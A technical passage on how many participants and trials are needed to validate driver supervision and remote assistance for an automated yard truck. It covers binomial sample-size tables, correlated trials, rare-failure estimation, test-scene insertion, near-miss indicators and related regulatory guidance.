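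The number of participants depends on how rare a failure the test has to rule out. If a share *R* of all users would succeed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen users all succeed is *Rⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that at least *R* would succeed, the test needs enough people for that chance to fall to 5% or less:

| Share of users who must succeed | Participants needed if nobody fails | Participants needed if one fails |
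|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 2006 code of practice for driver assistance from RESPONSE 3, a European industry project, counts 20 successes by 20 drivers as evidence that at least 85% of drivers could cope. A later code for automated driving, from the carmakers' research body EUCAR (2022), also covers controllability and customer clinics. A test with 20 people is cheap and finds serious design faults, but an interface that one driver in ten cannot cope with would pass it about 12% of the time.

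A larger test can also reject a good design. If 98% of drivers would brake in time for the dummy, the yard truck comfortably meets its 95% requirement, but the chance that all 59 drivers succeed is only 30%. The owner should plan for more participants, allow a few failures, and set both numbers before the test begins.

Remote assistance is easier to test because one assistant can judge many scenes. Thirty assistants who each judge ten unsafe paths provide 300 trials. These are worth less than 300 separate people, because an assistant who misreads one scene is more likely to misread the next. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the 300 trials carry as much information as:

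300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 158 independent trials

Even if nobody approved an unsafe path, the test would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.9%, which is not enough to confirm that it meets the 1% limit. The owner needs to test more assistants, because adding scenes for the same people would help less.

UN drafters have been inconsistent about sample-size calculations. On 30 April 2026, the European Commission proposed draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to use calculations to justify the number of participants. The same day, it proposed other guidance, on testing the system's fallback response, from which it had removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for sample size (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Manufacturers would instead justify their choice of scenarios. Testing varied scenarios matters because 59 successes in one scenario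 prove little about another. But where the fallback response includes a person, testing many scenarios with five participants each can't show how the slowest drivers behave.

Nuclear validation tests rarely have large samples either, because a plant has few crews. NUREG-0711 compensates by comparing several kinds of measure, such as plant performance, task times, awareness and workload, and by adding a margin in case crews vary more in service than in the test. This approach is sensible for trained crews who follow written procedures, but less convincing for a product sold to the public.

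### Testing for failures that almost never happen

If the supervised truck's software misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours and the driver fails to brake in one of every 20 such cases, the truck hits a pedestrian once in 200,000 hours. To show this from driving hours alone, the owner would need about 600,000 hours without such an accident, which would take one truck 150 years at 4,000 hours a year.

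Engineers therefore estimate the two parts separately and multiply the results. They measure how often the software misses people by running it on large numbers of recorded and simulated scenes, and they measure the driver's response by making the software fail on purpose. The calculation is valid only if drivers behave in the test as they do at work, which is doubtful. A test participant expects something to happen within the hour, unlike a driver who has seen no fault in two years. The measured driver failure rate of one in 20 is therefore probably too low, and no laboratory test of reasonable length can show by how much.

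Airports partly solve this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and lets the airport measure detection during normal work. A yard could do the same by adding recorded scenes with known answers to the assistants' queue, provided that the assistants' responses to them never reach a truck. One test scene in every 50 requests would give about 2,800 results a year. Remote assistance is easier to verify in this respect than supervision, because the owner can't safely test a supervising driver by making a moving truck ignore a real pedestrian.

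Near misses are another source of evidence. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on indicators that might reveal danger before a crash. The research used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one normal drive, using distance would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

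These indicators describe the traffic but provide little information about the operator. If an assistant approves a blocked path and the truck rejects it based on its own sensors, the assistant has failed but there is no near miss to record. The log must therefore include each answer that the truck overrode and what the assistant could see at the time.

Results also go out of date. An update that makes the truck better at passing pallets will change which requests reach the assistant, and those that remain will probably be harder. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers control AI in vehicles through audited company processes, so that each model update would not need a new approval, which is practical for software that changes every few weeks. The owner should still repeat the interface trial with recorded scenes whenever an update changes the questions that assistants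 receive.
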